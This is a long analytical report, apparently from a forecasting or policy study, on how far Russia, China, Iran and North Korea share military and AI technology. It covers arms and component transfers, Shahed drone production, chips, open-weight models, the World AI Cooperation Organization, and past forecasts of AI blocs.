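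The headline finding also seems to contain an arithmetic error. To Vima reports that Russia took part in 28.6% of events and China in 23.9%, and that together they were involved in more than half. But the top ten countries' shares add up to 124%, so an event between two of them must count towards both, and adding the Russian and Chinese shares counts every event between Russia and China twice. If those events made up just 2.5% of the total, the combined share would drop to half, and they probably made up more, because the two countries are close partners. The claim that Russia, China and Iran account for two-thirds of events has the same problem.

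The index also covers far more than a possible bloc. Turkey, a NATO member, appears almost as often as Iran, and India appears more often than Kazakhstan. The October update, described in EUalive's *New report tracks deepening far-right coordination in Europe and expanding authoritarian networks* (2026), discusses an agreement on Channel migrants between two opposition parties, Reform UK and France's National Rally. Nattrass (2026), in *The global Right-wing alliance is a fantasy*, calls it absurd to put such parties in the same category as the dictatorships of Russia and North Korea. Nattrass is defending the parties, but the objection also applies to using the index's total as evidence about the four states. The index's project lead, Domonkos Kovacs, says that the actors it follows have not yet formed a single bloc.

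A count that begins in January 2024 cannot show whether cooperation has grown since the 2010s or, without a matching count for democracies, whether authoritarian states cooperate unusually often. An earlier figure from the index put 2024 alone at more than 45,000 events, which would leave fewer than 27,000 for all the months that followed. That would imply a sharp fall in cooperation, though a change in the counting is a likelier explanation. The University of Pennsylvania's *Data Explorer* is better suited to measuring change over time. It tracks reports of 22 kinds of Russian and Chinese influence abroad since 2012, and divides the number of articles on each kind by all the articles published that month, so a growing supply of news does not look like growing influence. It does not cover transfers among the four countries, for which records of particular goods are more useful than any count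 of events.

### Russian weapons for China

Russia was the main supplier in its partnership with China for two decades. A 2025 paper from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, uses SIPRI data to list Russia's deliveries between 1992 and 2014, which included more than 100 combat aircraft, more than 300 transport helicopters, 12 diesel submarines and at least 12 S-300 air-defence systems. China modelled its HQ-9 air-defence system on the S-300, much as it had based its J-11 fighter on Russia's Su-27.

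The copying annoyed Moscow, but Western sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 left it with few other partners, and it began to sell China some of its best equipment. China received Su-35 fighters from 2016 and the S-400 air-defence system in 2018. The dispute continued after these sales, and in 2019 Russia's state arms corporation, Rostec, publicly complained of more than 500 cases of illicit technology transfer to China.

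Sales then declined as China learned to make more of its own weapons. SIPRI calculated in 2025 that China's imports of major arms fell by 64% between 2015–19 and 2020–24. Mathieu Boulègue argues in CEPA's *The China-Russia Meta Threat* (2026) that Moscow now has little to gain from closer cooperation on military technology, because China is eroding Russia's technical lead and could overtake it in export markets. In the sharing model, Russia's yearly gain B shrinks as China buys less, and Russia incurs the loss L through commercial competition even if China never becomes an enemy.

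Russia still sells China military capabilities that China finds hard to develop alone. In September 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published an analysis of leaked contracts in which Russia agreed to supply a Chinese airborne battalion with equipment including 37 light assault vehicles and 11 self-propelled anti-tank guns that aircraft can drop by parachute. Russia also agreed to train the battalion. The training matters more than the number of vehicles because Russian paratroopers have decades of experience in dropping armour and China has little. The institute's analysts thought the documents looked genuine but warned that someone might have altered parts of them. The contracts are also better evidence of what the two sides agreed than of what Russia has delivered.

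American officials have described deeper transfers. In September 2024 Kurt Campbell, then US deputy secretary of state, said that Russia was helping China with submarines, missiles and aircraft design in return for its support. Washington has published little evidence for this, and Campbell was trying to persuade European governments to put pressure on Beijing. By contrast, *Has the China-Russia Partnership Peaked?* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, finds that Moscow still limits full transfers of military technology, and that neither country wants to give the other anything that would reduce its own advantage.

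ICDS cites the prosecution of Russian scientists as a sign of these limits. In 2024 Russian courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years in prison and Alexander Shiplyuk to 15. Both had worked on hypersonic flight at the same institute in Novosibirsk. According to Reuters, investigators suspected Shiplyuk of handing over secrets at a scientific conference in China in 2017, but he said the information was freely available online. Colleagues protested that the institute had checked its scientists' papers for secrets before presentation.

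The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether China obtained missile secrets or the security service punished ordinary academic contact. A rise in prosecutions could reflect more Chinese spying or just more zealous enforcement. Either way, long prison sentences give Russian specialists a strong reason to say little to Chinese colleagues. Fear of punishment made Soviet experts in China similarly guarded in the 1950s.

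### Chinese components for Russia

Russia began to import military technology from China after 2014, with poor results at first. German engines for its Buyan-M warships were no longer available, so the shipyards fitted the last four ships with engines that China built under Western licences. The Chinese-built engines fell short in power, flexibility and fuel consumption, according to CEPA's 2025 paper.

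After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Chinese supplies became essential to Russia. By 2023, the same paper reports, China provided 89% of Russia's imported microchips, and 47% of the chip-making equipment in Russia was Chinese. China was also Russia's only foreign source of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Before the invasion, China had shipped Russia practically no nitrocellulose, an ingredient of gunpowder, but it sent about 700 tonnes in 2022 and 1,300 in 2023. Because the surge began only in May 2022, the monthly rate rose by only about a quarter.

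ICDS also reports, citing Ukrainian sources, that in 2024 China provided 70% of Russia's imports of ammonium perchlorate, an essential ingredient of ballistic missile fuel. This figure is less certain than the trade records because Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese help, and its sources may not see everything Russia buys.

China has sold Russia hardly any heavy weapons apart from a few armoured vehicles. It prefers to sell goods it can describe as civilian, such as millions of small drones and an off-road vehicle that Russian troops call the "golf car" and have used in assaults. CEPA's 2026 report records how Chinese officials have explained this policy. In January 2025 a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations said that the battlefield would look different if China had really sent military supplies. That July the foreign minister, Wang Yi, reportedly told his European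 Union counterpart that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat, because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. If so, B is large for China. L is small because the chips and chemicals that Russia uses up in the war create little risk for China later.

China is more cautious about tools that would let Russia make such goods itself. ICDS writes that China has no interest in delivering advanced machine tools that could turn Russia into an industrial competitor. Yet it also reports Ukrainian claims that advanced Chinese machinery helped the Votkinsk plant raise its output of Iskander-M ballistic missiles between 2023 and 2024. Both could be true if China sells machines for making more of what Russia already designs, but not the equipment and know-how for building such machines. ICDS lists no tools that China refused, so its claim is an inference from China's interests.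 Customs codes can't settle the matter because they put simple and sophisticated machines in the same broad groups.

Chinese customs recorded about $245 billion of trade with Russia in 2024 and about $228 billion in 2025, the first fall since the invasion of Ukraine. Sales through Hong Kong, Kazakhstan and Turkey make it harder to estimate how many restricted goods reached Russia. According to ICDS, China supplied 37–38% of Russia's imports in 2023–24. But Russia accounts for only a small part of China's trade, and large Chinese banks have limited their dealings with Russian clients because they fear American sanctions.

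ICDS writes that Moscow's long-term aim is to replace all imports in arms production, including Chinese ones. This shows that Russia does not regard Chinese components as a permanent basis for its arms industry. ICDS also calls the aim "hardly a sign of confidence", but any government at war would prefer to make its own weapons, even if it trusted its suppliers completely.

### Iranian drones made in Russia

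Among the four countries, Iran's sale of drone technology to Russia is the clearest case of a supplier handing over production. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* described leaked documents from a factory at Alabuga, in the Russian region of Tatarstan, including a plan to make 6,000 of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drones by September 2025. Workers would start by reassembling drones that Iran had shipped in pieces, and then make the airframes themselves. In the final stage the factory would produce more than 4,000 drones with little or no Iranian help. Under this plan, the transfer would go from licensed assembly to designs and production equipment in about two years, less time than Shenyang needed to learn to assemble Su-27 kits well.

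According to more documents that a hacker group published in 2024, Russia's drone deal with Iran was worth about $1.75 billion, part of which Russia paid in gold. Iran first asked for $375,000 per drone, and they agreed on about $193,000 for an order of 6,000. Leaked documents like these can record terms that later changed, but the production that followed broadly matches the plan.

Western and Ukrainian intelligence estimates reported by CNN in August 2025 put about 90% of the production steps for Shahed drones in Russia, which was making more than 5,500 a month. The estimated cost of each drone had fallen from around $200,000 in 2022 to $70,000. A fall of almost two-thirds is plausible for a factory that grew so fast, though the estimates come from Russia's opponents. Satellite images of new production halls and workers' housing at Alabuga support part of the account, but they don't show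 what the drones cost or where the parts come from.

China also helped Russia upgrade the drones, according to ICDS, and CEPA's 2025 paper describes Chinese components as central to Russian drone production. The drones have an Iranian design and Chinese parts and are built in a Russian factory, which brings them closer to pooled technology than anything else the four countries have made. But the countries made separate deals, and nobody has published evidence of a joint programme like Ryad, which had a common standard and a council of designers.

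It is harder to establish what Iran received in return. It got money, gold and, in 2023, Yak-130 training jets. It also announced that year that it would buy Su-35 fighters, but none appeared when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Under heavy sanctions, Iran resembled the desperate supplier in the sharing model, which settles for a smaller payment now. Once Alabuga could make the drones alone, Iran had little leverage left to press Russia for the fighters.

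### What Russia and China did in Iran's wars

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States also struck Iranian nuclear sites. Russia and China condemned the attacks, but there was no public sign that either sent weapons during the fighting. Putin pointed out that the partnership treaty he had signed with Iran that January contained no defence clause, and said Tehran had not asked for military help.

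Iran received more help when the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. According to Kurlantzick, China provided satellite navigation, radar systems and electronic-warfare technology, and seemed ready to supply shoulder-fired missiles. The Lowy Institute reports that China also shared satellite intelligence. Russia sent drones that incorporated lessons from the war in Ukraine, and American and European officials say it helped with drone targeting, cyberwarfare and signals intelligence. The drones were probably improved versions of Iran's own Shahed.

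Kurlantzick describes this help as critical, whereas CEPA's 2026 report calls the Russian and Chinese responses "muted" and says Iran was isolated in practice. Much of the difference comes from what each expects of a partner: Kurlantzick considers whether Iran received anything that helped it fight on, while CEPA considers whether Russia and China united with it, which they did not. Both countries sent things they could deliver quietly and stop at once, and neither risked its own forces. Fear of entrapment could explain this behaviour, but so could indifference to Iran's fate.

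The evidence for the transfers is also thin. Most of it comes from officials of Iran's wartime enemies or their allies. Recovered parts would help, but they could not show whether a Chinese radar component left China before or during the war. None of the accounts mentions designs or production equipment going to Iran during the war, so it seems to have received only finished goods and information.

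### North Korean shells and what Russia sent back

Russia and North Korea have exchanged more since 2023 than any other pair among the four except Russia and China. North Korea supplied roughly half of the ammunition Russian artillery fired on the Ukrainian front in the second half of 2025, according to CEPA. It also sent troops to fight for Russia, at first in the Kursk region. Both governments denied the deployment or avoided the subject for months, then confirmed it in April 2025.

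Estimates of how many shells North Korea has sent Russia vary with the method used. Reuters and the Open Source Centre, a British research group, used satellite images and shipping records to follow four Russian ships between August 2023 and March 2025. They counted 64 voyages and almost 16,000 containers, which they estimated carried between four and six million shells. That estimate assumes about 250 to 375 shells per container, because the images show only the containers. A monitoring team from eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, estimated as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024 alone. That figure is the top of the team's range, and it may include smaller ammunition that the ship-tracking estimate left out.

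That team exists because Russia used its Security Council veto in March 2024 to end the panel of experts that had monitored United Nations sanctions on North Korea. A state that takes part in a secret transfer can therefore sometimes shut down a source that reveals it. Wreckage is harder to suppress, and in January 2024 investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, examined a North Korean missile that had hit Kharkiv in Ukraine. It contained more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them bearing the names of American companies. Dates on the parts showed that North Korea had assembled the missile after March 2023, less than a year before it hit Kharkiv. The brand names don't show whether the companies knew where their parts would end up, since the chips had probably passed through several traders.

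In return, the eleven-government team reported in 2025, Russia gave North Korea at least one Pantsir air-defence vehicle, jamming equipment and oil beyond the limit set by sanctions. It also supplied what may be the most valuable item, data on how North Korean missiles performed in combat. Ukrainian officials told Reuters that the missiles had become much more accurate during 2024, hitting within 50 to 100 metres of their targets. North Korea thus improved its weapons by selling them, without Russia having to give away any designs. North Korean soldiers also learned to fight among drones.

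Less is certain about satellites, long-range missiles and submarines, the areas that worry South Korea most. In May 2024 North Korea tried to launch a satellite on a rocket with a new engine that burned liquid oxygen and petroleum. South Korean officials suspected Russian help, partly because the change of fuel was so abrupt. The rocket exploded soon after take-off. The failure does not rule out Russian help, because good documents and foreign advisers cannot guarantee a working product, as the Spey engine in Xian showed. The Lowy Institute says only that Russia "appears" to have refined some technology from its partners and passed it to North Korea.

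Russia pledged in 2026 to draw up a five-year plan for military cooperation with North Korea, according to EUalive. The plan could outlast the war in Ukraine, but Russia's demand for shells will probably fall when the war ends, and it would then have less reason to give North Korea sensitive technology in exchange. Khrushchev similarly became less generous to Mao once he no longer needed support at home.

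### Durable or near its limit?

In assessments of the China–Russia partnership published in June 2026, CEPA describes a "durable authoritarian alignment", while ICDS believes the relationship is close to exhausting its potential. But they agree on most of the facts. Both say that neither government wants a formal alliance, that Russia depends on China far more than China does on Russia, and that there are limits to the military technology the two countries will share.

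CEPA expects China and Russia to stay together even if the war in Ukraine ends, because both governments regard the partnership as essential for standing up to the West. Xi and Putin have met or spoken nearly 50 times since 2013, and their officials have built links in trade, media and defence. CEPA also notes that hardly anyone in 2016 foresaw how much China would do for Russia's war effort. That is a fair warning against dismissing the partnership, but it isn't a reason to expect the partnership to deepen further.

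ICDS examines how much further cooperation between China and Russia can grow. The one large gas pipeline between them has run at full capacity since late 2024, and China is in no hurry to commit to another. Chinese companies have invested $16.5 billion in 24 projects in Russia since 2014, or about $1.5 billion a year, compared with €10 billion in the EU and Britain in 2024 alone. The two states also have competing interests in Central Asia and the Arctic. Some of these limits could change quickly, since a decision in Beijing would start work on a second pipeline that would more than double capacity.

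Military exercises fit either view. The Lowy Institute cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of exercises that involved at least two of the four states. There were 61 between 2003 and 2021, or about three a year, and 35 between 2022 and 2025, or almost nine a year. However, after two decades of exercises, Russian and Chinese forces have never fought together, and CEPA notes that they still prefer to act side by side instead of as one force.

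The think tanks mostly apply different tests of durability. ICDS asks whether technology transfer is getting deeper, and evidence from arms sales, machine tools and spy trials suggests that it isn't. CEPA asks whether cooperation will continue, which seems likely from the flow of components, at least while the war lasts. A partnership can be both shallow and long-lived, as the Soviet bloc's cooperation on IBM-compatible computers was. Depth matters more for forecasting shared AI development, because trade in chips and drones could continue for decades without either side training the other's engineers.

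ICDS also says that relations between China and Russia depend on cordial contact between Putin and Xi, and CEPA puts their personal bond at the centre of its account. Both leaders are now in their seventies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that changes of leader endanger authoritarian alliances. China and Russia have no alliance, so a successor in either capital could reduce cooperation without breaking any treaty.

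## What these states share in AI: chips, models, research and institutions

Trade between China and Russia recovered in 2026 after falling the year before. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) reports more than $185 billion in trade for the first eight months, 28.4% more than a year earlier. But trade totals are a poor measure of AI cooperation, because customs data don't record transfers of model weights or training know-how.

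### Chips

China has a strong reason to keep its AI chips at home because it does not make enough of them. The United States and its allies stop Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, and most or all would go to Chinese companies. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and output has probably grown since then. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

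Russia has obtained restricted American processors through third countries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight AI processors, so the shipments may have contained almost 9,000. To send Russia as many in 2025, Huawei would have had to divert more than 4% of the output Kessler estimated, when its Chinese customers wanted more chips than they could get.

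The sharing model leaves out this kind of shortage. If the supplier loses C each year because it cannot use the chips it shares at home, sharing is worthwhile only if B is greater than qL + C. L is small for chips, because they age quickly and the supplier can refuse to replace them, so C probably matters more than distrust does. If Chinese production caught up with demand, C would fall towards zero, and China could start selling Russia large numbers of AI chips without trusting it any more than before. A forecaster who saw those sales rise might wrongly conclude that the partnership had deepened.

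Some Chinese companies risk more from sanctions than others. The United States put Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019, so Huawei has less to lose from selling to Russia than a Chinese bank has from handling the payment. The United States also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. That might worry a buyer in Malaysia, but it would hardly worry one in Moscow, who cannot legally buy the American alternatives anyway.

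CEPA reported that China accounted for 89% of Russia's microchip imports in 2023, but that figure doesn't show how many AI chips Russia gets. Missiles and drones mostly use ordinary chips, and customs codes group AI processors with other computer parts. The Chinese help that officials described during Iran's 2026 war isn't evidence either way about AI chips.

### Models

Russian developers have built on Chinese open-weight models. Yandex, which runs Russia's largest search engine, reported in February 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen 2.5, a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Russian bank T-Bank also built its T-Pro and T-Lite models on Qwen 2.5. Starting from existing weights takes much less computing power than training from scratch, which is especially useful in a country short of chips.

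But Alibaba gave Yandex only what it had given everyone else. If Beijing fell out with Moscow, Alibaba could deny Yandex future versions only by withholding them from the public too. In September 2025 Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, which left Russian developers in the same position as American ones. Building on Qwen resembles the Soviet bloc's use of IBM's architecture, since in both cases the owner of the original decided what to reveal and when.

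Iranian developers have used American models in the same way. In 2024 the Iranian company Part released Dorna, a Persian-language model based on Meta's Llama 3. The models a country's developers build on are therefore weak evidence of its geopolitical alignment.

Access to weights that a Chinese company withholds from the public would be much better evidence of a bloc. But outsiders would probably learn of such access only from a leak, an announcement, or a Russian model that suddenly performed far better than Russia's own chips and data could explain.

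The Russian government does not seem content to rely on foreign models. In July 2026 Putin signed a law that sets requirements for domestic AI models and introduces the categories of "sovereign" and "national" models, according to *Россия и Китай договорились обмениваться опытом регулирования искусственного интеллекта* (2026) in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. If Russians must train a sovereign model from scratch, a model based on Qwen would not qualify. Russia also wants to replace Chinese components in its weapons, which suggests a similar reluctance to depend on foreign technology.

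### Research

Russia has more to gain from joint AI research than China does, and its leaders have asked for more of it than they can easily get. Two statements in early 2025 set out Russian intentions. On 1 January the Kremlin published an order from Putin telling the government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and leading AI developer, to expand AI cooperation with China. A month later Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, told Reuters that the bank planned joint projects with Chinese researchers.

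In *Headline or Trend Line?* (2021), Margarita Konaev and colleagues at Georgetown University examined joint publications and investments and found that AI cooperation between China and Russia had grown steadily since 2016 but was still small compared with each country's cooperation with the United States. The war in Ukraine has since cut many of Russia's ties with Western science, so China's share of Russia's international research collaboration could rise even if the number of Chinese-Russian papers stayed the same.

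Counts of joint papers are an imperfect measure of how much AI knowledge these states share, because scientists publish many results openly while companies keep secret how they train their best models. One Chinese engineer who spent a year with a Russian training team might transfer more knowledge than a hundred joint papers on image recognition.

China limits that kind of exchange. In 2020 it added technologies for personalised recommendation, speech and text analysis to its list of those that need an export licence. The rule covers exports to any country, including Russia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The concern was mainly about the United States, but a government that fears losing its experts' knowledge may also be wary of sending them to Russia.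 On the Russian side, prosecutions of hypersonics specialists discourage contact.

### The October 2026 communiqué

Li Qiang and Mikhail Mishustin, the prime ministers of China and Russia, signed a joint communiqué in St Petersburg on 21 October 2026, after the 31st regular meeting of their governments. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the two sides intend to follow the development of AI together, exchange experience of regulating it, and strengthen their cooperation on AI law. They also want to promote AI that is accessible, fair and useful to the public.

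Nearly all of the AI cooperation the newspaper describes is an exchange of views. The most likely exception is a plan to share practical results, but that plan is part of cooperation on AI governance, so it probably covers things like testing rules rather than training code. None of the commitments would oblige China to supply chips or model weights.

The two governments also agreed to respect each state's sovereignty and its right to regulate AI under its own laws. A bloc with common rules would have to limit that right, as Comecon's computer programme did when it required members to follow common technical standards. Russia's law on sovereign models, then three months old, would have been an obvious source of friction if the two countries had tried to write common rules.

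Chinese accounts of the meeting give AI a modest place. China Daily reports that the two sides agreed to foster "new drivers of development" in AI, biotechnology and the digital economy. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry lists nine key areas for cooperation, including trade, energy, aerospace and finance, but not AI. The standing committees that reported to the prime ministers cover investment, energy, cultural exchanges, the regular meetings themselves, and cooperation between China's northeast and Russia's Far East, and none is for AI. Officials may handle AI at a lower level, though a project as large as joint model training would surely need more senior attention.

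Small differences between the two sides' documents can be informative. *A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (Przychodniak, 2025) used discrepancies in the statements that followed meetings of Chinese and Russian leaders between 2022 and 2025 to identify contentious issues. On AI, the Russian newspaper emphasises regulation, while the Chinese one emphasises economic growth. That could reflect different priorities, or just what each journalist found interesting.

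The prime ministers meet every year, so forecasters can check each new communiqué for signs of a deeper partnership, such as a named AI project with a budget and a deadline. The previous communiqué, available in Sinocism's *Joint Communiqué on the 30th Regular Meeting Between the Premiers* (2025), followed a meeting in Hangzhou in November 2025.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence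 Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that six of its members signed, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia's government formally accepted the agreement the same month, according to Казаков (2026) in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

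China, Russia and Iran are therefore all in the organisation, but so are Brazil and Indonesia, which are democracies. Vietnam has a territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea, and Georgia fought a war with Russia in 2008. States that distrust each other this much would be unlikely to join a body that required them to share sensitive technology.

The agreement seems to require little of its members. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI and its global governance. The agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to another Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026). The report mentions no duty to supply chips, data or models and no scale of payments,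 although the parts on structure or membership could include rules on money.

孙 and 周 also report that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" restrictions on its AI development. Chinese state media have a reason to make membership sound painless, but the assurance is hard to reconcile with a bloc, whose members would have to deny outsiders something.

The organisation's first priority is to help developing countries through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries' needs with what others can supply, and encourage members to build open-source AI together. All of these could spread Chinese technology, and Chinese companies would probably gain customers. But non-members will also be able to use the open-source AI.

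Technical standards could bind members more tightly. RCC lists harmonising them among WAICO's main functions, along with making members' systems work together. A government that built its public services around one set of AI standards could find it harder to leave, as users of the Soviet bloc's computers did. The effect would depend on whether the standards differed from those used elsewhere, since standards that American and European products could also meet would make switching easier.

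Xi Jinping made China's most specific promises in a speech the day after the signing. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), he pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. He also said China would help deploy its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries and set up AI application centres with groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS.

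China makes these offers to developing countries in general, so WAICO membership does not seem to give a country a right to them. The training pledge is also small, at 1,000 places a year. Even if the 37 members other than China took them all, they would average about 27 each. A short course in using AI would not teach anyone to train a frontier model. Soviet experts, by comparison, were supposed to spend about three years training the staff of China's steel plants.

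Chinese officials present WAICO as a supporter of the United Nations, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres calling it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions can be true, because an organisation can endorse the UN's goals while giving its host more influence than the UN would.

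The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a smaller group that includes Russia and Iran, also keeps its AI commitments loose. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which members agree to support each other's AI investment projects "on a voluntary basis" and to coordinate their rules and technical standards while respecting national sovereignty. The group's association of banks is supposed to help with investment, which could matter if it led to loans for data centres. China has also kept talking to Washington about AI, which was a subject of Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026).

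### Where the blocs leak

American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Alibaba's published weights have also helped Russia's main search company. American use of Chinese models is now common enough to worry Congress, and House committee chairs published a report on it in November 2026.

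Authoritarian states have also joined American arrangements. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration with partner governments on securing the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, signed it in January 2026. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department had allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

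The Emirates have belonged to BRICS alongside China, Russia and Iran since 2024, and they are members of the Arab League, with which Xi promised to set up an AI centre. But they buy their most important AI hardware from the United States, and Washington has made them choose between American and Chinese hardware. In 2023 the head of the Emirati AI company G42 told the *Financial Times* that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

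The American arrangement comes closer to a bloc than WAICO does, because it makes access to chips depend on how a country deals with outsiders. It is also transactional. A July 2026 headline displayed beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* linked a relaxation of chip curbs for the Emirates to their support in the Iran conflict. If Washington trades better access for wartime support, it can take that access away when the support is no longer useful.

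Kazakhstan deals with both sides more openly. In November 2025 it announced a deal of about $2 billion for Nvidia chips. Eight months later its AI minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership in creating the organisation. Countries that can get American chips and Chinese training have little reason to give up either unless one side forces them to.

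### How deep the links are

The table rates each link on the four levels of transfer. The American sales to the Gulf are included for comparison.

| Link | What the recipient gets | Level of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Any Chinese AI chips sold to Russia or Iran | Processors, as far as Chinese shortages allow | Finished goods |
| Chinese open-weight models in Russia | Weights that anyone may download and adapt | Finished goods; adapting them is close to licensed assembly |
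| Joint research by Chinese and Russian scientists | Published methods and some personal contact | A small contribution to design ability |
| October 2026 communiqué | Views and experience, mainly on regulation | None |
| WAICO | Training, contacts and possibly common standards | Mostly none; some basic skills |
| American chips for the Gulf | Processors for large data centres | Finished goods |

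These links are all shallower than the joint weapons testing by German and Soviet engineers at Lipetsk and Kama, or China and Pakistan's joint work on the JF-17 fighter. Even the Soviet bloc's computer programme went further, assigning each country particular machines to build. The Soviet Union's 1957 promise of a sample atomic bomb was specific enough for China to accuse it of breaking its word, but a promise to exchange experience is so vague that neither China nor Russia could easily prove the other had broken it. Shallow cooperation can deepen quickly, however, as Soviet nuclear help to China did between 1954 and 1957. Current AI cooperation is therefore better evidence about the next year or two than about the next ten.

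## Forecasts of AI blocs and the record of such forecasts

Several forecasts extend well beyond the next year or two. The most detailed come from people who work on AI, who expect governments to share very little, even with allies. Predictions of an authoritarian bloc come mostly from foreign-policy specialists, who seldom say what its members would share.

### What forecasters assume about allies

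Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagine month by month how AI might surpass human abilities. In their story a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research, and Chinese spies steal the weights of one of its models in February 2027. America's allies learn almost nothing. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean release to outsiders, so it tells the British nothing about the models it uses internally. In August the White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence network (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) limited access to some copies of a newer model, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. In October a whistleblower reveals a far more advanced model, and the allies realise that they have seen only obsolete ones. The access they were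 given falls below the lowest of the four levels of transfer, because the US government could end it at any time.

China also works alone in the story and never gives Russia chips or weights. It has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power in 2027 and gives nearly all of it to one company. Russian spies fail to steal the model, and the algorithmic secrets they obtain help little because Russia has no notable project of its own. In both of the story's endings, the decisive agreement is between the United States and China.

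Kokotajlo and colleagues based the story on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and engineering. They say that everything after 2026 is much less certain. The story is better evidence of what such experts find plausible than of how allies behave. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since published *AI 2040* (2026), in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a deal among all major powers. The group describes *AI 2040* as a recommendation, so it doesn't belong in a record of forecasts.

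In the chapter *The Project* of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the leading American labs would merge "voluntarily" under the government's lead, Congress would spend trillions, and democracies would form a coalition. According to a reader's notes, *AGI as National Security*, he modelled the coalition on the Quebec Agreement. That is an awkward precedent, because within three years the US Congress ended the cooperation that the agreement had promised.

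In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared the essay with events up to May 2026. Many of the technical forecasts did well. For example, Aschenbrenner predicted that models would improve by spending much longer on a problem, and OpenAI released such a model a few months later. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and no coalition had formed. Washington had also loosened its export controls, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Dubach chose which predictions to count, and some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so the verdict could change. Still, the contrast between the technical and political forecasts is plausible, because computing power follows trends that a forecaster can extend, while a coalition depends on a few governments' decisions.

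Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar coalition, which he called an "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the chip supply chain, keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. They would share the benefits with countries that supported them, until even the adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain. The plan depends on the democracies staying together and on excluded countries having no good alternative supplier, so an authoritarian bloc with enough chips of its own would weaken it. The physicist Max Tegmark objected to the idea in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that people are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, a coalition could build such AI first and still be unable to control it.

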